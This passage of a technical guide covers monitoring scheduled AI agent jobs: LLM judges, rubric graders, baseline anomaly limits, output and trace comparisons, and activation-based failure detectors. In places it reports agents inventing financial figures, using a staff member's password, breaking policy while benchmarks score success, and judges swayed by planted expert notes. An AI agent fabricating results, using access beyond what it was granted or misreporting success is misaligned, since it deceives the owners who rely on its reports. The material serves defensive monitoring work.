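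Giving the judge tools should help more, because it can then query the database instead of relying on the trace. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 pieces of agent work, including web research, file management, database changes and office documents. It used F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, to measure how well a judge identifies successful runs.

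| Judge | Can inspect the results? | File tasks | Database tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 60 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 60 | 66 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 73 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 76 | 73 | 75 |

Tools raised the overall score by about 13 points, with the largest gain on slide presentations and a much smaller one on database tasks, which are closest to the recall job. The file and database runs were roughly half successes and half failures, so a judge that approved everything would score about 67 on them. GPT-5 mini with database access did no better. A stronger model without tools did as well on database tasks as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with tools.

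Giving the judge more opportunities to inspect the results also helped, especially when it had started with only a few. Increasing the amount of reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5 mini did better overall at the medium setting than at low or high.

Even a judge that finds the right evidence may not act on it. Brown and colleagues gave four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, tools to inspect finished work. After recording each judge's normal verdict, they repeated the test with a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

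In one case, an agent had correctly copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then marked the run as failed because the expert disagreed. In the case of the 12 made-up employees, a judge without a note made 30 tool calls, found the original 300,000 and rated the work 25% complete. When given a note saying the work was finished, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated the work 95% complete.

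With a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. The instruction also reduced the share of its own wrong verdicts that the judge corrected when given the note, from 30% to 12%.

When a judge checks a scheduled job, its prompt can easily include an earlier verdict that could sway it, such as the status "Succeeded", an alert or the agent's summary. Brown and colleagues tested notes from a supposed expert, so an agent's own claim may have less influence than those notes did. It still seems safer to withhold earlier verdicts until the judge has given its own.

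### Graders in current products

Some agent products now include a separate grader. In Anthropic's hosted agents, the owner can write a rubric of criteria for the finished work. The grader checks the work against the rubric in its own context window, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. If the work fails a criterion, the agent gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times by default.

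*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, describes an agent that writes a short report on the costs of charging stations for electric cars. The rubric requires figures for a company's losses to come from its annual or quarterly filing. The grader rejected a first draft that cited a news article and a second that cited a press release on the regulator's website. It accepted the third after about 13 minutes in total.

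This is a demonstration with one report, so it gives no error rate. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders usually fail by approving everything. If the rubric asks only whether the report covers a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on that topic and approve the report without opening a source. For the recall job, "for each product named in the digest, quote the sentence in its notice that describes the hazard" would be a better criterion than "the digest is accurate".

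An idle session could also hide a failure. According to Anthropic, a session becomes idle both when the work passes grading and when the agent has used up its attempts. A wrapper that waits only for the session to finish would treat both as success. The wrapper should send the success signal only when the recorded result is `satisfied`.

AWS's *Detecting silent agent failures with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore optimization* describes a service that looks for patterns across many runs. The service sorts problems in traces into 11 categories and groups similar ones in daily, weekly or monthly reports. In a demonstration with ten sessions, it found one in which an investment agent had invented financial figures without calling any data tool, although the session had completed successfully. AWS gives no figures for missed failures or false alarms. Because the service analyses traces, it can detect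 a missing tool call more easily than a write that returned success but saved nothing.

Wu has used a model as a judge in a daily scheduled job that criticises the assistant's output from the day before. The judge has found real problems, including a fabrication, but it has also made mistakes. It looked for a file in the wrong place, and it reported that a complete message had been cut off because of how it sampled the text. Wu gives no counts, so we can't tell how often the judge is right.

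A judge makes most sense for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a digest exaggerates a hazard. A query can check whether message 5531 exists. Wu's experience also suggests monitoring the judge like any other job, with a run record and a heartbeat, because a judge that stops running won't report any problems.

### The right result by a forbidden route

A run can pass every read-back check and still break a rule. Suppose the table rejects the recall agent's login, and the agent finds a staff member's password in a shared file and uses that instead. All 29 rows would be correct, but the owner would want to know that the agent had used someone else's password.

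Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. They examined customer service runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. In retail, GPT-5 completed 58% of tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to follow the rules.

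The definition is broad enough to include misstating a policy or leaving a customer's question unanswered, so these percentages are not rates of forbidden actions. In the GPT-5 airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed by hand, 35% of the violations were actions that broke policy, and most of the rest concerned what the agent said.

Code can check a scheduled job's trace to see which tools the agent called, which login it used, how many rows it changed and whether an approval came before a deletion. The change log adds evidence that the trace may lack. If the agent deleted every row in the recall table and rebuilt it correctly, the final contents would look right, but the log would show thousands of deletions.

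It is even better to make forbidden actions impossible. The recall agent needs to add and correct rows, so its table writer should not have permission to delete them. A judge can then focus on questions that require interpretation, such as whether the agent was right to skip a notice as "outside our product range".

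## Setting limits for a new run from the runs before it

A job's owner can write source rules and read-back queries only for the failures they foresee. Comparing a run's numbers with those from earlier runs can also expose failures that nobody expected. Today's recall run added 29 rows, while each of the 14 good runs before it added 37 to 45, which looks suspicious even to someone who knows nothing about feed 7.

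Limits based on earlier runs can also keep up with a growing job. AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon Glue Data Quality* describes a retailer with a rule that daily sales must exceed $1 million. A few months later, daily sales pass $2 million. Then the program that collects data from some stores fails without an error, and recorded sales drop by 25%. The rule still passes because the total is well above $1 million.

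### Which numbers to compare

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, developed at Microsoft, that sets such limits automatically. It works on tables that a program refreshes every hour or day, one column at a time. For each column it calculates simple statistics, such as the row count, the average, the largest value and the share of non-empty fields. It also measures how much the mix of values has changed since the previous run.

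An agent job that writes rows can use the same numbers, plus others from its run record, such as the number of tool calls, the length of the digest and the cost.

The most useful numbers are those that never change in good runs. Tu and colleagues give the example of a job that always produces 50 rows, one for each US state. If it produces 10, something is almost certainly wrong. In the recall job, the number of readable feeds should always be 12.

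A total can hide the loss of a small source. Feed 7 usually supplies about 12 of the 41 rows, so its absence is easy to see. If feed 8 had failed on a day when it had 3 notices, the job would have added about 38 rows, which is normal. Separate limits for each feed help catch failures in feeds that publish every day. For the others, the owner has to rely on the feed reader to detect a broken response.

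### How far from the average is too far

The 14 good runs average 41 rows, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.32. Today's run is 12 rows, or 5.2 standard deviations, below the average.

Suppose the owner will accept a check that flags 1% of good runs. Tu and colleagues use three formulas to turn such a rate into limits. In each, μ is the average, σ the standard deviation, and β the distance from the average at which the check raises an alarm.

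By Chebyshev's inequality, at most (σ/β)² of good runs will be β or more away from the average, however the row counts are distributed. Limiting false alarms to 1% of good runs requires a β of 10σ, or 23.2 rows, so the check accepts anything from about 18 to 64 rows and misses today's failure. A 5% limit narrows the range to about 31 to 51 rows, which would catch the failure but could cause as many as 13 false alarms a year.

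Some numbers are a problem only when they are high, such as the distance between today's mix of values and yesterday's. For these, Tu and colleagues use a one-sided bound, Cantelli's inequality, which is σ²/(β² + σ²). An owner who worried only about missing rows could use it too, but it barely helps at 1%, where β is 9.95σ and the lower limit is still about 18.

Tu and colleagues assume that counts, averages and shares are normally distributed. The false alarm rate is then 1 − erf(β/(σ√2)), where erf is the error function, which most statistics software includes. For a 1% false alarm rate, β is 2.58σ, or 6 rows, and the range is about 35 to 47 rows.

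The normal limits are based on a bell curve because a sum of many small, independent contributions tends towards one. Recall notices are not always independent, though. If a manufacturer has used the same faulty battery in 30 products, it may publish 30 notices in one day. The limits could therefore cause more than 1% false alarms, especially at the upper end.

All three formulas also treat the average and the standard deviation as exact, although the owner has estimated them from only 14 runs. A t-based prediction interval allows for this. For one new run, the formula in NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS* is

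average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from a standard table that gets larger as the history gets shorter. With 14 runs and a 1% false alarm rate, t is 3.01, so the limits are 41 ± 7.2.

| Method | Range at 1% | Today's 29 rows | Share of good runs at least this far from 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 17.8 to 64.2 | Pass | At most 3.7% |
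| Normal | 35.0 to 47.0 | Flagged | About 1 in 4 million |
| t-based | 33.8 to 48.2 | Flagged | About 1 in 4,000 |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumptions. Fourteen runs are too few to show how often a good run would be this extreme, so "1 in 4 million" means little more than "very unusual". The t-based range is a sensible default for a number like this one, which varies evenly around its average. NIST cautions that when the range is used to predict a single new value, as it is here, it is less reliable if the data are not close to normal.

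### Ranking the new run instead

Another approach ignores the distances and uses only the new run's rank among the past runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the standard version, called conformal anomaly detection. Each run gets a score that is higher for stranger runs, such as the number of rows by which it falls short of 41. The check counts the past runs that score at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by the number of past runs plus 1. The result is a p-value, and the check flags the new run if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false alarm rate.

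None of the 14 good runs had as few as 29 rows, so today's p-value is (0 + 1)/(14 + 1), or 6.7%. A run with 36 rows or 0 rows would get the same p-value.

With n past runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A 1% test therefore can't flag anything until the job has 99 past runs, which takes a weekday job about four and a half months. Checking for both too few and too many rows, at 0.5% each, requires 199 past runs.

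Every method has this limit unless it assumes something about the shape of the data. Suppose 14 of 15 good runs have exactly 41 rows and one has 29. If every order was equally likely, the odd run had a 1 in 15 chance of coming last, where any sensible check would flag it. The Chebyshev range above therefore doesn't guarantee a 1% false alarm rate either. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) builds on a version by Saw that allows for an estimated average and standard deviation. With 14 runs, Saw's version can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 15.

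The rank-based test needs a long history, but it assumes only that good runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same runs is equally likely. A job that grows or follows a weekly pattern breaks this assumption, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data collected over time often break it.

The owner can test the assumption that the runs are exchangeable by ranking each good run against the ones before it. The p-values from these rankings should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A departure from that pattern is direct evidence that the data are not exchangeable, according to *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026). For example, if new runs keep ranking near the top, the job is probably growing.

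The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of past runs. Suppose many owners each collect 99 good runs and flag any new run below their lowest. Their false alarm rates will average 1%, but about one owner in 20 will have a rate of 3% or more, because none of that owner's 99 runs happened to be very low.

### Choosing checks within a false alarm budget

Every extra check adds false alarms, so Tu and colleagues choose a small set that catches as many faults as possible while keeping false alarms within a fixed limit. Because they have few real faults to learn from, they use a program that damages a good column in 60 ways, covering ten common kinds of fault. It might multiply every number by 10, 100 or 1,000, blank out half the values, or delete 90% of the rows. They estimate each check's recall as the share of damaged versions it flags.

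The selection then works as follows:

1. Build several ranges for each number, from narrow to wide, and calculate the false alarm bound for each.
2. For each possible check, count the damaged versions that it catches and the checks chosen so far do not. Divide this count by the check's false alarm bound.
3. Take the check with the highest result, and add it if the bounds still sum to no more than the budget.
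4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no checks are left.
5. Compare the chosen set with the best single check, and keep whichever catches more.

Here is an invented example for the recall job, with a budget of 1% and six damaged copies of a good run:

| Check | False alarm bound | Damage it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of empty fields | 0.2% | Blank dates; blank brand names |
| Share of empty dates | 0.2% | Blank dates |
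| Rows outside 33 to 49 | 0.5% | A large feed missing; every row doubled |
| Length of the digest | 0.3% | Digest cut in half |
| Number of tool calls | 0.4% | One step repeated 50 times |

The check on the share of empty fields is selected first because it catches two faults and adds only 0.2 percentage points to the false alarm rate. The check on empty dates then catches no further faults. The row count check catches two more and adds 0.5 points, and the digest length check catches one more and adds 0.3, which brings the total to the 1% limit. Adding the check on tool calls would raise the total to 1.4%, so using it as well would mean accepting more false alarms than the limit allows.

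Adding up the bounds assumes the worst case, in which no two checks raise a false alarm on the same run. If each bound is right, the real false alarm rate should be lower.

Taking the best value at each step doesn't always produce the best set. Tu and colleagues prove that the set their procedure picks catches at least 32% as many of the damaged versions as the best possible set. Another known procedure guarantees 63%, but it was too slow for hundreds of candidate checks. An owner with ten candidates can try every combination.

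### How well the method worked at Microsoft

Tu and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's own data jobs, half of them numeric and half text, and followed each column through 60 consecutive runs.

To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the method 30 runs and had it check the next real run for faults. They did this 30 times per column, for 60,000 tests in total, and counted every alarm as false. This seems fair, because the data were important enough for engineers to have fixed most faults, and the researchers found none when they inspected 100 of the columns by hand.

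The recall tests replaced the 31st run of each column with a similar column from elsewhere in Microsoft's data, using 20 replacements per column, for 40,000 tests. A separate set of tests damaged the 31st run with the same ten kinds of fault that the method uses to choose its checks.

The method had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 alternatives. These included commercial tools from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, standard statistical tests and several machine learning methods. The paper shows precision and recall only as points on a graph, without exact values, but it does report several other results:

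- The real false alarm rate was always below the target, as one would expect from cautious bounds.
- A history of 28 runs gave the best precision, but the method remained competitive with 14 or even 7.
- It typically chose three checks for a numeric column and two for a text column. Allowing only one or two made the results worse.
- Comparing the mix of values with the previous run added little, so an owner can keep a few summary numbers and delete the raw data.
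- The hardest faults to detect were small changes to individual characters, such as one wrong digit in a number. Missing digits were also hard to detect in numeric columns.

One wrong digit in a row barely changes any average, so these limits can't replace comparing each row with its notice.

The tests probably overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary job. They had two faulty runs for every three good ones, and precision would be much lower on a job that fails once in a hundred runs. The tests with damaged data also favour the method because it was tuned on the same kinds of damage. Replacing a whole column is a more independent test, but it only loosely resembles a missing feed. Tu and colleagues also tried three real incidents that Microsoft's engineers remembered, and the method detected all three. In one, a daily file had grown from about 4 KB to 21 KB.

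Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ had high precision but low recall in this comparison, because they used the same settings for every column. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021), however, had found that when both tools inferred their own rules from text columns, Google's raised false alarms on over 90% of the columns and Amazon's on over 20%. Given a column of dates from March 2019, for instance, Google's tool allowed only the dates it had seen, so its rule would have raised a false alarm on 1 April.

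Newer tools automate more of the work. AWS's anomaly detection starts after three runs and learns trends and weekly patterns. In August 2026 AWS added a second mode, which predicts from a constant baseline, according to Classmethod's *[Update] I tried out anomaly detection with the new FIXED mode* (2026). AWS recommends it for numbers without a clear pattern and for jobs that run at irregular times. In *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026), agents write the rules, and a separate component checks that the limits are plausible for the data before anyone uses them.

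Tu and colleagues tested data tables, not agents, so their results don't show how well limits on tool calls or cost would work. Naagarajan and Streif found that failing agents can work longer than successful ones or do less work, so a check on tool calls should have both an upper and a lower limit.

### Weekdays and growth

A value within the normal range for the year can still be abnormal for the day. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* gives the example of 75°F, which is unremarkable over a whole year but very strange in January. The usual solution is to keep a separate baseline for each season or weekday.

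Splitting the baseline by weekday leaves few past runs in each group. Fourteen weekday runs include only two or three Fridays, and with three past runs the t-based limits are more than 11 standard deviations from the average. The owner should therefore split the baseline only where runs clearly differ, for example between Mondays and all other days.

The recall job doesn't need this. If its 14 good runs were the 14 weekdays before today, the Mondays had 41, 43 and 41 rows and the Fridays had 39 and 40, so nothing suggests that Fridays are quiet enough to explain 29 rows.

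For a job that grows steadily, Tu and colleagues set limits on the change between runs instead of the number itself, a technique called differencing. In their example, a website's daily row count rises from 100,000 to 103,000, 105,000, 106,000 and eventually 153,000. An average would describe these counts badly, but the daily increases of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 are fairly stable. For a weekly pattern, the method subtracts the value from the same day last week. The method uses a standard statistical test, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, to check whether a number needs differencing. If no form of differencing makes a number stable, the method stops using it.

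Differencing can hide failures in a job that doesn't need it. Today's recall run had 11 fewer rows than last Friday's. Over the previous two weeks, the same comparison gave changes between −7 and +5, and the t-based range for the next change is about −14 to +15. Each change combines the random variation of two runs, which makes the range wide enough for today's run to pass.

A program that compares each run with the one before it can also miss the second day of a failure. If feed 7 is still broken on Monday and the job adds 30 rows, the run will look fine because that is one more row than today. The program should instead compare each run with the last trusted one. Even then, limits that adjust to a job's growth can also adjust to a slow decline, so detecting a decline requires a different kind of check.

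### Lopsided numbers and frequent zeros

Cost and running time often have a few very high values and no very low ones. Of the 14 running times used earlier to set the heartbeat's grace time, 13 were between 5 and 7 minutes and one was 12. The t-based range for these times is 0.4 to 11.7 minutes, so an agent that gave up after two minutes would pass, although no good run has been that short.

NIST offers a version for skewed data that takes the logarithm of each value, calculates the limits from the logarithms, and converts those limits back to the original units. The range is then 2.9 to 12.1 minutes, so a two-minute run would fail the check.

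The logarithm of zero is undefined, and some counts are zero on most days. Suppose a small manufacturer's feed has notices on about half of weekdays, and never more than three in a day. Any lower limit based on the average will be below zero, so the check will never detect that the feed has stopped.

Counting how many runs in a row have had no notices works better. If each day has a 50% chance of a notice, independently of the others, any given seven runs in a row have only a 0.8% chance of all being empty. The check will detect that the feed has stopped, though it might take over a week. It would take less time for a busier feed.

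### When the baseline contains failures

A check can miss a failed run if it includes that run in the baseline. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. Today's run is 5.2 standard deviations below the average of the other 14 runs, but if the check includes today's run when it calculates the average and standard deviation, the distance falls to 2.9 and the run passes.

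Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, explain why this happens. An extreme value increases the standard deviation, which makes the value look less extreme. In a group of n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average. With ten values the maximum is 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything.

Leaving today's run out of its own baseline solves this only for today. If the program then adds today's 29 rows to the baseline, the t-based range widens from about 34–48 to about 28–52. If feed 7 is still broken on Monday and the job adds 29 rows again, the run will pass.

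AWS's tool treats a flagged value as normal for later runs unless someone excludes it, so an owner who ignores the first alert may not get a second.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the average with the median (the middle value) and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Their score for a value is 0.6745 × (value − median)/MAD, and they suggest investigating any value that scores above 3.5 or below −3.5. The recall runs have a median of 41 and a MAD of 2, so today's run scores −4.05. The acceptable range is about 31 to 51.

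Adding today's run to the baseline leaves this range unchanged, and the check would keep flagging runs with 29 rows until the baseline contained four of them. The range is therefore a good choice when nobody has confirmed that every past run was good, but it is less sensitive than the t-based range when they all were. It also fails for a count that is zero on most days, because the MAD is then zero.

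Rank-based tests lose sensitivity in the same way. If a baseline of 99 runs includes one undetected failure with 29 rows, the next run with 29 rows has a p-value of 2%, and a 1% test lets it through. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that this is the usual effect of hidden failures in the baseline. They make the test miss more failures without causing more false alarms, as long as failed runs tend to score as stranger than good ones.

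Bashari and colleagues found that automatically deleting the most extreme past runs can push the false alarm rate above its target, because it also removes good runs that happened to be unusual. In the recall job, deleting the runs with 37 and 45 rows would narrow the t-based range to 35–47, although nothing was wrong with either run.

They recommend having a person check the most extreme past runs and remove only the confirmed failures. For the recall job, the owner might compare the three lowest and three highest runs with their stored feeds, which should take less than an hour.

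A flagged run should stay out of the baseline until someone has looked at it, and join if it turns out to be good. Permanently excluding every flagged run would slowly narrow the limits, just as automatic deletion does. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) describes a system for text data that updates its rules to accept flagged data when a user confirms they are correct. Confirmed failures should stay in the run records with a note of their cause, since Iglewicz and Hoaglin point out that such errors are often repetitive.

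### The first ten runs

A new job has no baseline at all, and the first few runs add little. The table shows how the limits would change if the average stayed at 41 and the standard deviation at 2.32:

| Past good runs | t-based range at 1% | Smallest possible rank-based p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4 to 67.6 | 25% |
| 5 | 29.3 to 52.7 | 17% |
| 10 | 33.1 to 48.9 | 9% |
| 14 | 33.8 to 48.2 | 7% |
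| 30 | 34.5 to 47.5 | 3% |
| 99 | 34.9 to 47.1 | 1% |

The t-based range becomes useful somewhere between five and ten runs and improves slowly after that. Until then, a person should compare every run with its sources, and these checked runs become the first trusted runs. Tu and colleagues assume that engineers already check the early runs when they set up a data job, so their method can treat those runs as good.

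The owner can also use a rough rule from the start. An AWS example requires the row count to be at least 90% of the lowest of the last three runs and at most 120% of the highest. The last three recall runs had 39, 42 and 43 rows, so today's limits would be about 35 and 52, and the rule would flag today's 29 rows. It would have passed all 11 earlier runs that had three runs before them. The percentages are guesses, though, and a job that varies more would need wider limits. The rule should use the last three trusted runs; otherwise, today's failure would reduce Monday's lower limit to 26.

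For some jobs, the owner can set limits using older data from the job's sources. If the recall feeds still list last month's notices with their dates, the owner can count how many appeared on each weekday before the job existed. These counts won't exactly match the rows the agent would have added, since it skips duplicates and products the retailer doesn't sell. But they show how much the number of notices varies from day to day and whether Mondays are different, which ten runs are too few to show.

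## Comparing written outputs and action sequences with earlier runs

A digest can have a normal length, cost and row count and still describe something that never happened. A program has to turn the digest's text into numbers before it can compare the content with that of earlier digests. It can do the same with the trace, which records how the agent produced the text.

### Turning a digest into numbers

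The simplest method is to have a program count a digest's words, sections, links and product names, then set limits for each count as it would for rows. Counting messages would have exposed the fault in one of Wu's incidents, where a report reached the user as three messages instead of four while its 12 tests passed.

Wu also counted different kinds of claims in one job's output. After Wu added instructions against fabrication, long causal chains and "therefore" arguments became 53% to 92% less common, and claims labelled with the strength of their evidence rose from none to about nine a day. If such counts suddenly moved back toward their old levels, the owner would have a reason to read the digest closely.

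Counts can't detect a change of subject. For that, a program can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common embedding model turns a text into 384 numbers. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Two identical texts score 1.

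The program can average the embeddings of the trusted digests and measure how close a new digest is to that average. It can also find the single earlier digest that is closest to the new one. With invented numbers, the recall job might look like this:

| Digest | Similarity to the trusted average | Similarity to the closest earlier digest |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 trusted digests | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
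| Today's, with feed 7 missing | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One about an invented industry crisis | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Yesterday's, sent again | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The digest about a crisis is unlike anything the job has written before, so it is worth checking. It could still be true, because a large battery recall might also fill a digest with one unfamiliar story, and the only way to find out is to check the sources.

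If a job sends yesterday's digest again, the repeat passes a check against the average of earlier digests because yesterday's digest is included in that average. To catch the repeat, the program needs an upper limit on how similar a new digest can be to any single earlier one.

Today's digest passes both checks. It describes 29 real recalls in the usual style, and its wording doesn't show that there should have been about 41.

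A single invented sentence would also be hard to find this way, because the rest of the digest would keep the embedding close to normal. Comparing one paragraph at a time should help, though short paragraphs vary more.

### Output that repeats an earlier run

A job might repeat an earlier output because a server returned an old copy of a feed, or because the job failed to save its new digest and sent the old file again.

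An exact copy of an earlier output is easy to find and strong evidence of a fault, because agents rarely write the same text twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 tasks ten times each with identical inputs, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. If a 164-word digest matches yesterday's word for word, some program has probably sent the old text again. Very short outputs are an exception, since "No new recalls today" can be correct on both days.

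Two digests that differ only in the date at the top would fail an exact comparison, so the program should count shared phrases instead. A 164-word digest contains 160 overlapping five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, and the other 155 (97%) still match. Two digests about different recalls would share little beyond their standard phrases.

The agent might also describe yesterday's recalls in new words, which phrase matching would miss. The program can catch this by using notice numbers to check how many of the notices behind today's digest were also behind yesterday's. For this job there should normally be none, apart from corrected notices.

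Other jobs can correctly produce the same output on every run. A daily report on open invoices should hardly change if nobody has paid or sent one. Storing a hash of each source's data in the run record makes it possible to tell a correct repeat from a stale one. If the sources have changed but the report has not, the report is probably stale. If the sources are the same but the report is very different, the agent may have invented something.

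### Comparing the steps of two runs

A trace becomes comparable once a program reduces it to the names of the tools in the order the agent called them. Yagubyan compares two such sequences with this formula:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Today's recall run made 42 calls: 12 to read feeds, 29 to write rows and 1 to post the digest. A run with 41 rows would make 54 calls. The edit distance between the two runs is 12, so their similarity is 1 − 12/54, or 0.78.

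For this job, that result mostly repeats the row count, so two good runs with 37 and 45 rows score only 0.86 against each other. Treating repeated calls as one step and setting separate limits on the counts works better. Every good run then becomes "read feeds, write rows, post digest", and a run that stopped before posting would score 0.67 against a baseline of 1.

Across Yagubyan's tasks, the average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, the values the agent passed to the tools. Vague instructions lowered both figures. Yagubyan also split the combinations of task and model into two halves by how similar their tool sequences were. Agents completed 90% of runs correctly in the more consistent half and 61% in the other.

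This shows which jobs are likely to be reliable, but it doesn't show that a run that differs from the others is the one that failed. Yagubyan also found no significant link between varying arguments and failure, though this may depend on the tools. In the commercial data services described earlier, for example, one wrong search term reduced the number of results from 28,417 to zero.

Consistent runs can also all be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs by four models, reports accuracy of 82% to 87% on tasks where a model followed at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% where it followed four or more. This pattern reversed on the hardest questions, where 52 of the 61 combinations of question and model with consistent paths were wrong.

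When a sequence differs, a reviewer needs to know where. The tool in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) lines up a coding agent's run with a reference run and marks the blocks of actions that are missing or in a different order. *Good to Go* (2026) proposes recording the tool calls from one run of a periodic task and replaying them in later runs, to avoid most of the variation. This would make the recall job's steps more predictable, but the content of its output would still need checking every day.

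A program can also combine many measurements of a trace. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run to 14 numbers describing its tool use, structure and output. It then compares an old and a new version of an agent by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number varies and which numbers tend to vary together. This calculation needs more runs than numbers, so the recall job's 14 trusted runs would be one too few, and a stable result would take many more.

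### Scoring a run by its distance from trusted runs

Naagarajan and Streif use a simpler distance that treats each number separately. They apply it to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Their main agent, Llama-3.1-8B, produces a list of 4,096 activations just before each action.

The method works in four steps:

1. For each position in the list, calculate the average μ and the standard deviation σ over the trusted runs.
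2. Score each step t of the new run by its distance from the average. If h is the step's list of activations and d is the length of the list, the score is z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d.
3. Give the run the score of its most unusual step.
4. Flag the run if its score is above a threshold that only a chosen share of trusted runs exceed, 10% in the main results.

The double bars mean squaring the numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a list has four numbers, and today's values are 1, −1, 2 and 0 standard deviations from their averages. The squares of these deviations add up to 6, so the score is √6/√4, or 1.22.

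The method can also include other signals, such as tool errors or the distance of the run's text embedding from the trusted average. It expresses each signal in standard deviations from its trusted average and adds them with equal weights. It uses no failed runs to set the weights or the threshold, so it suits a scheduled job that may not have failed yet. With only 14 trusted runs, though, a 10% threshold would be near the second-highest score, so one odd run could change it a lot.

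The main test used the 660 customer service runs described earlier, of which 64 succeeded and could serve as trusted runs. When scoring a trusted run, the program left that run out of the baseline.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
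| Judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, so its scores are based on the probability it assigned to that label. It had no access to the database. Advani's judges also did poorly on similar tasks.

The rows for length and steps matter because they involve no understanding of the run. If failing runs tend to be longer, any score that rises with length will appear to detect failure, so a complicated score is worth having only if it beats these simple counts. Activations beat transcript length by 0.147, a comparison that Naagarajan and Streif planned in advance. Activations beat the number of steps by only about 0.07, and the two confidence intervals overlap. After a statistical adjustment for length, the activation score drops to 0.679, and the text embedding scores 0.543, which is close to guessing.

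### Why omissions are hard to find in a trace

Most failures in this test were omissions. In one, an airline agent looked up a customer's details and then handed the customer to a human without making the change the customer needed. No tool returned an error. Some successful runs end with the same kind of hand-off, so the ending alone doesn't show that the run failed.

Many trace monitors look for loops, but an agent can stop early without repeating any calls. Naagarajan and Streif searched for repeated tool calls and found them in only 27% of failing runs, compared with 14% of trusted ones. In the recall job, an agent that skipped 12 of 41 notices would make the same kinds of call in the same order as on any other day, but the coverage check described earlier would detect the missing notices.

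Tool errors made some of the failures easier to detect. On a separate set of 73 failures and 62 successes with no tool errors, activations scored only 0.624, and the text embedding scored 0.582, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing. These figures are the most relevant to failures that leave no error.

Most job owners can't use activations, because only someone who runs the model can record them. A provider of a closed model normally returns just the text and some usage data, so checks on a job in ChatGPT or Claude Code have to use text, tool errors and counts.

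The text score also depends on things other than the agent's success. In an earlier test, the score used only the agent's side of the conversation, yet it reached 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a smaller model did. Similarly, if an agency changed how it writes its notices, the wording of the recall job's digest might shift without any failure.

Hidden failures in the trusted baseline also lower text scores more than activation scores. When failed runs made up 30% of the baseline, the text score fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while the activation score hardly changed. Each run contributes only one text embedding to the average, so a bad run has more influence. Activations are averaged over individual steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal, so the average shifts less.

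Even the combined signals would produce many false alarms on a reliable job. In the earlier test, they caught 63% of failures at a 10% false alarm rate. At those rates, if a job fails 1% of the time, only 6% of the flagged runs would be real failures.

### Detectors tested on artificial or rule-based faults

Other studies report much higher scores, but those scores depend on how the researchers obtained the failures and what data they trained the detector on. Supervised detectors learn from runs labelled good or bad, while one-class detectors, such as Naagarajan and Streif's, learn only from good runs.

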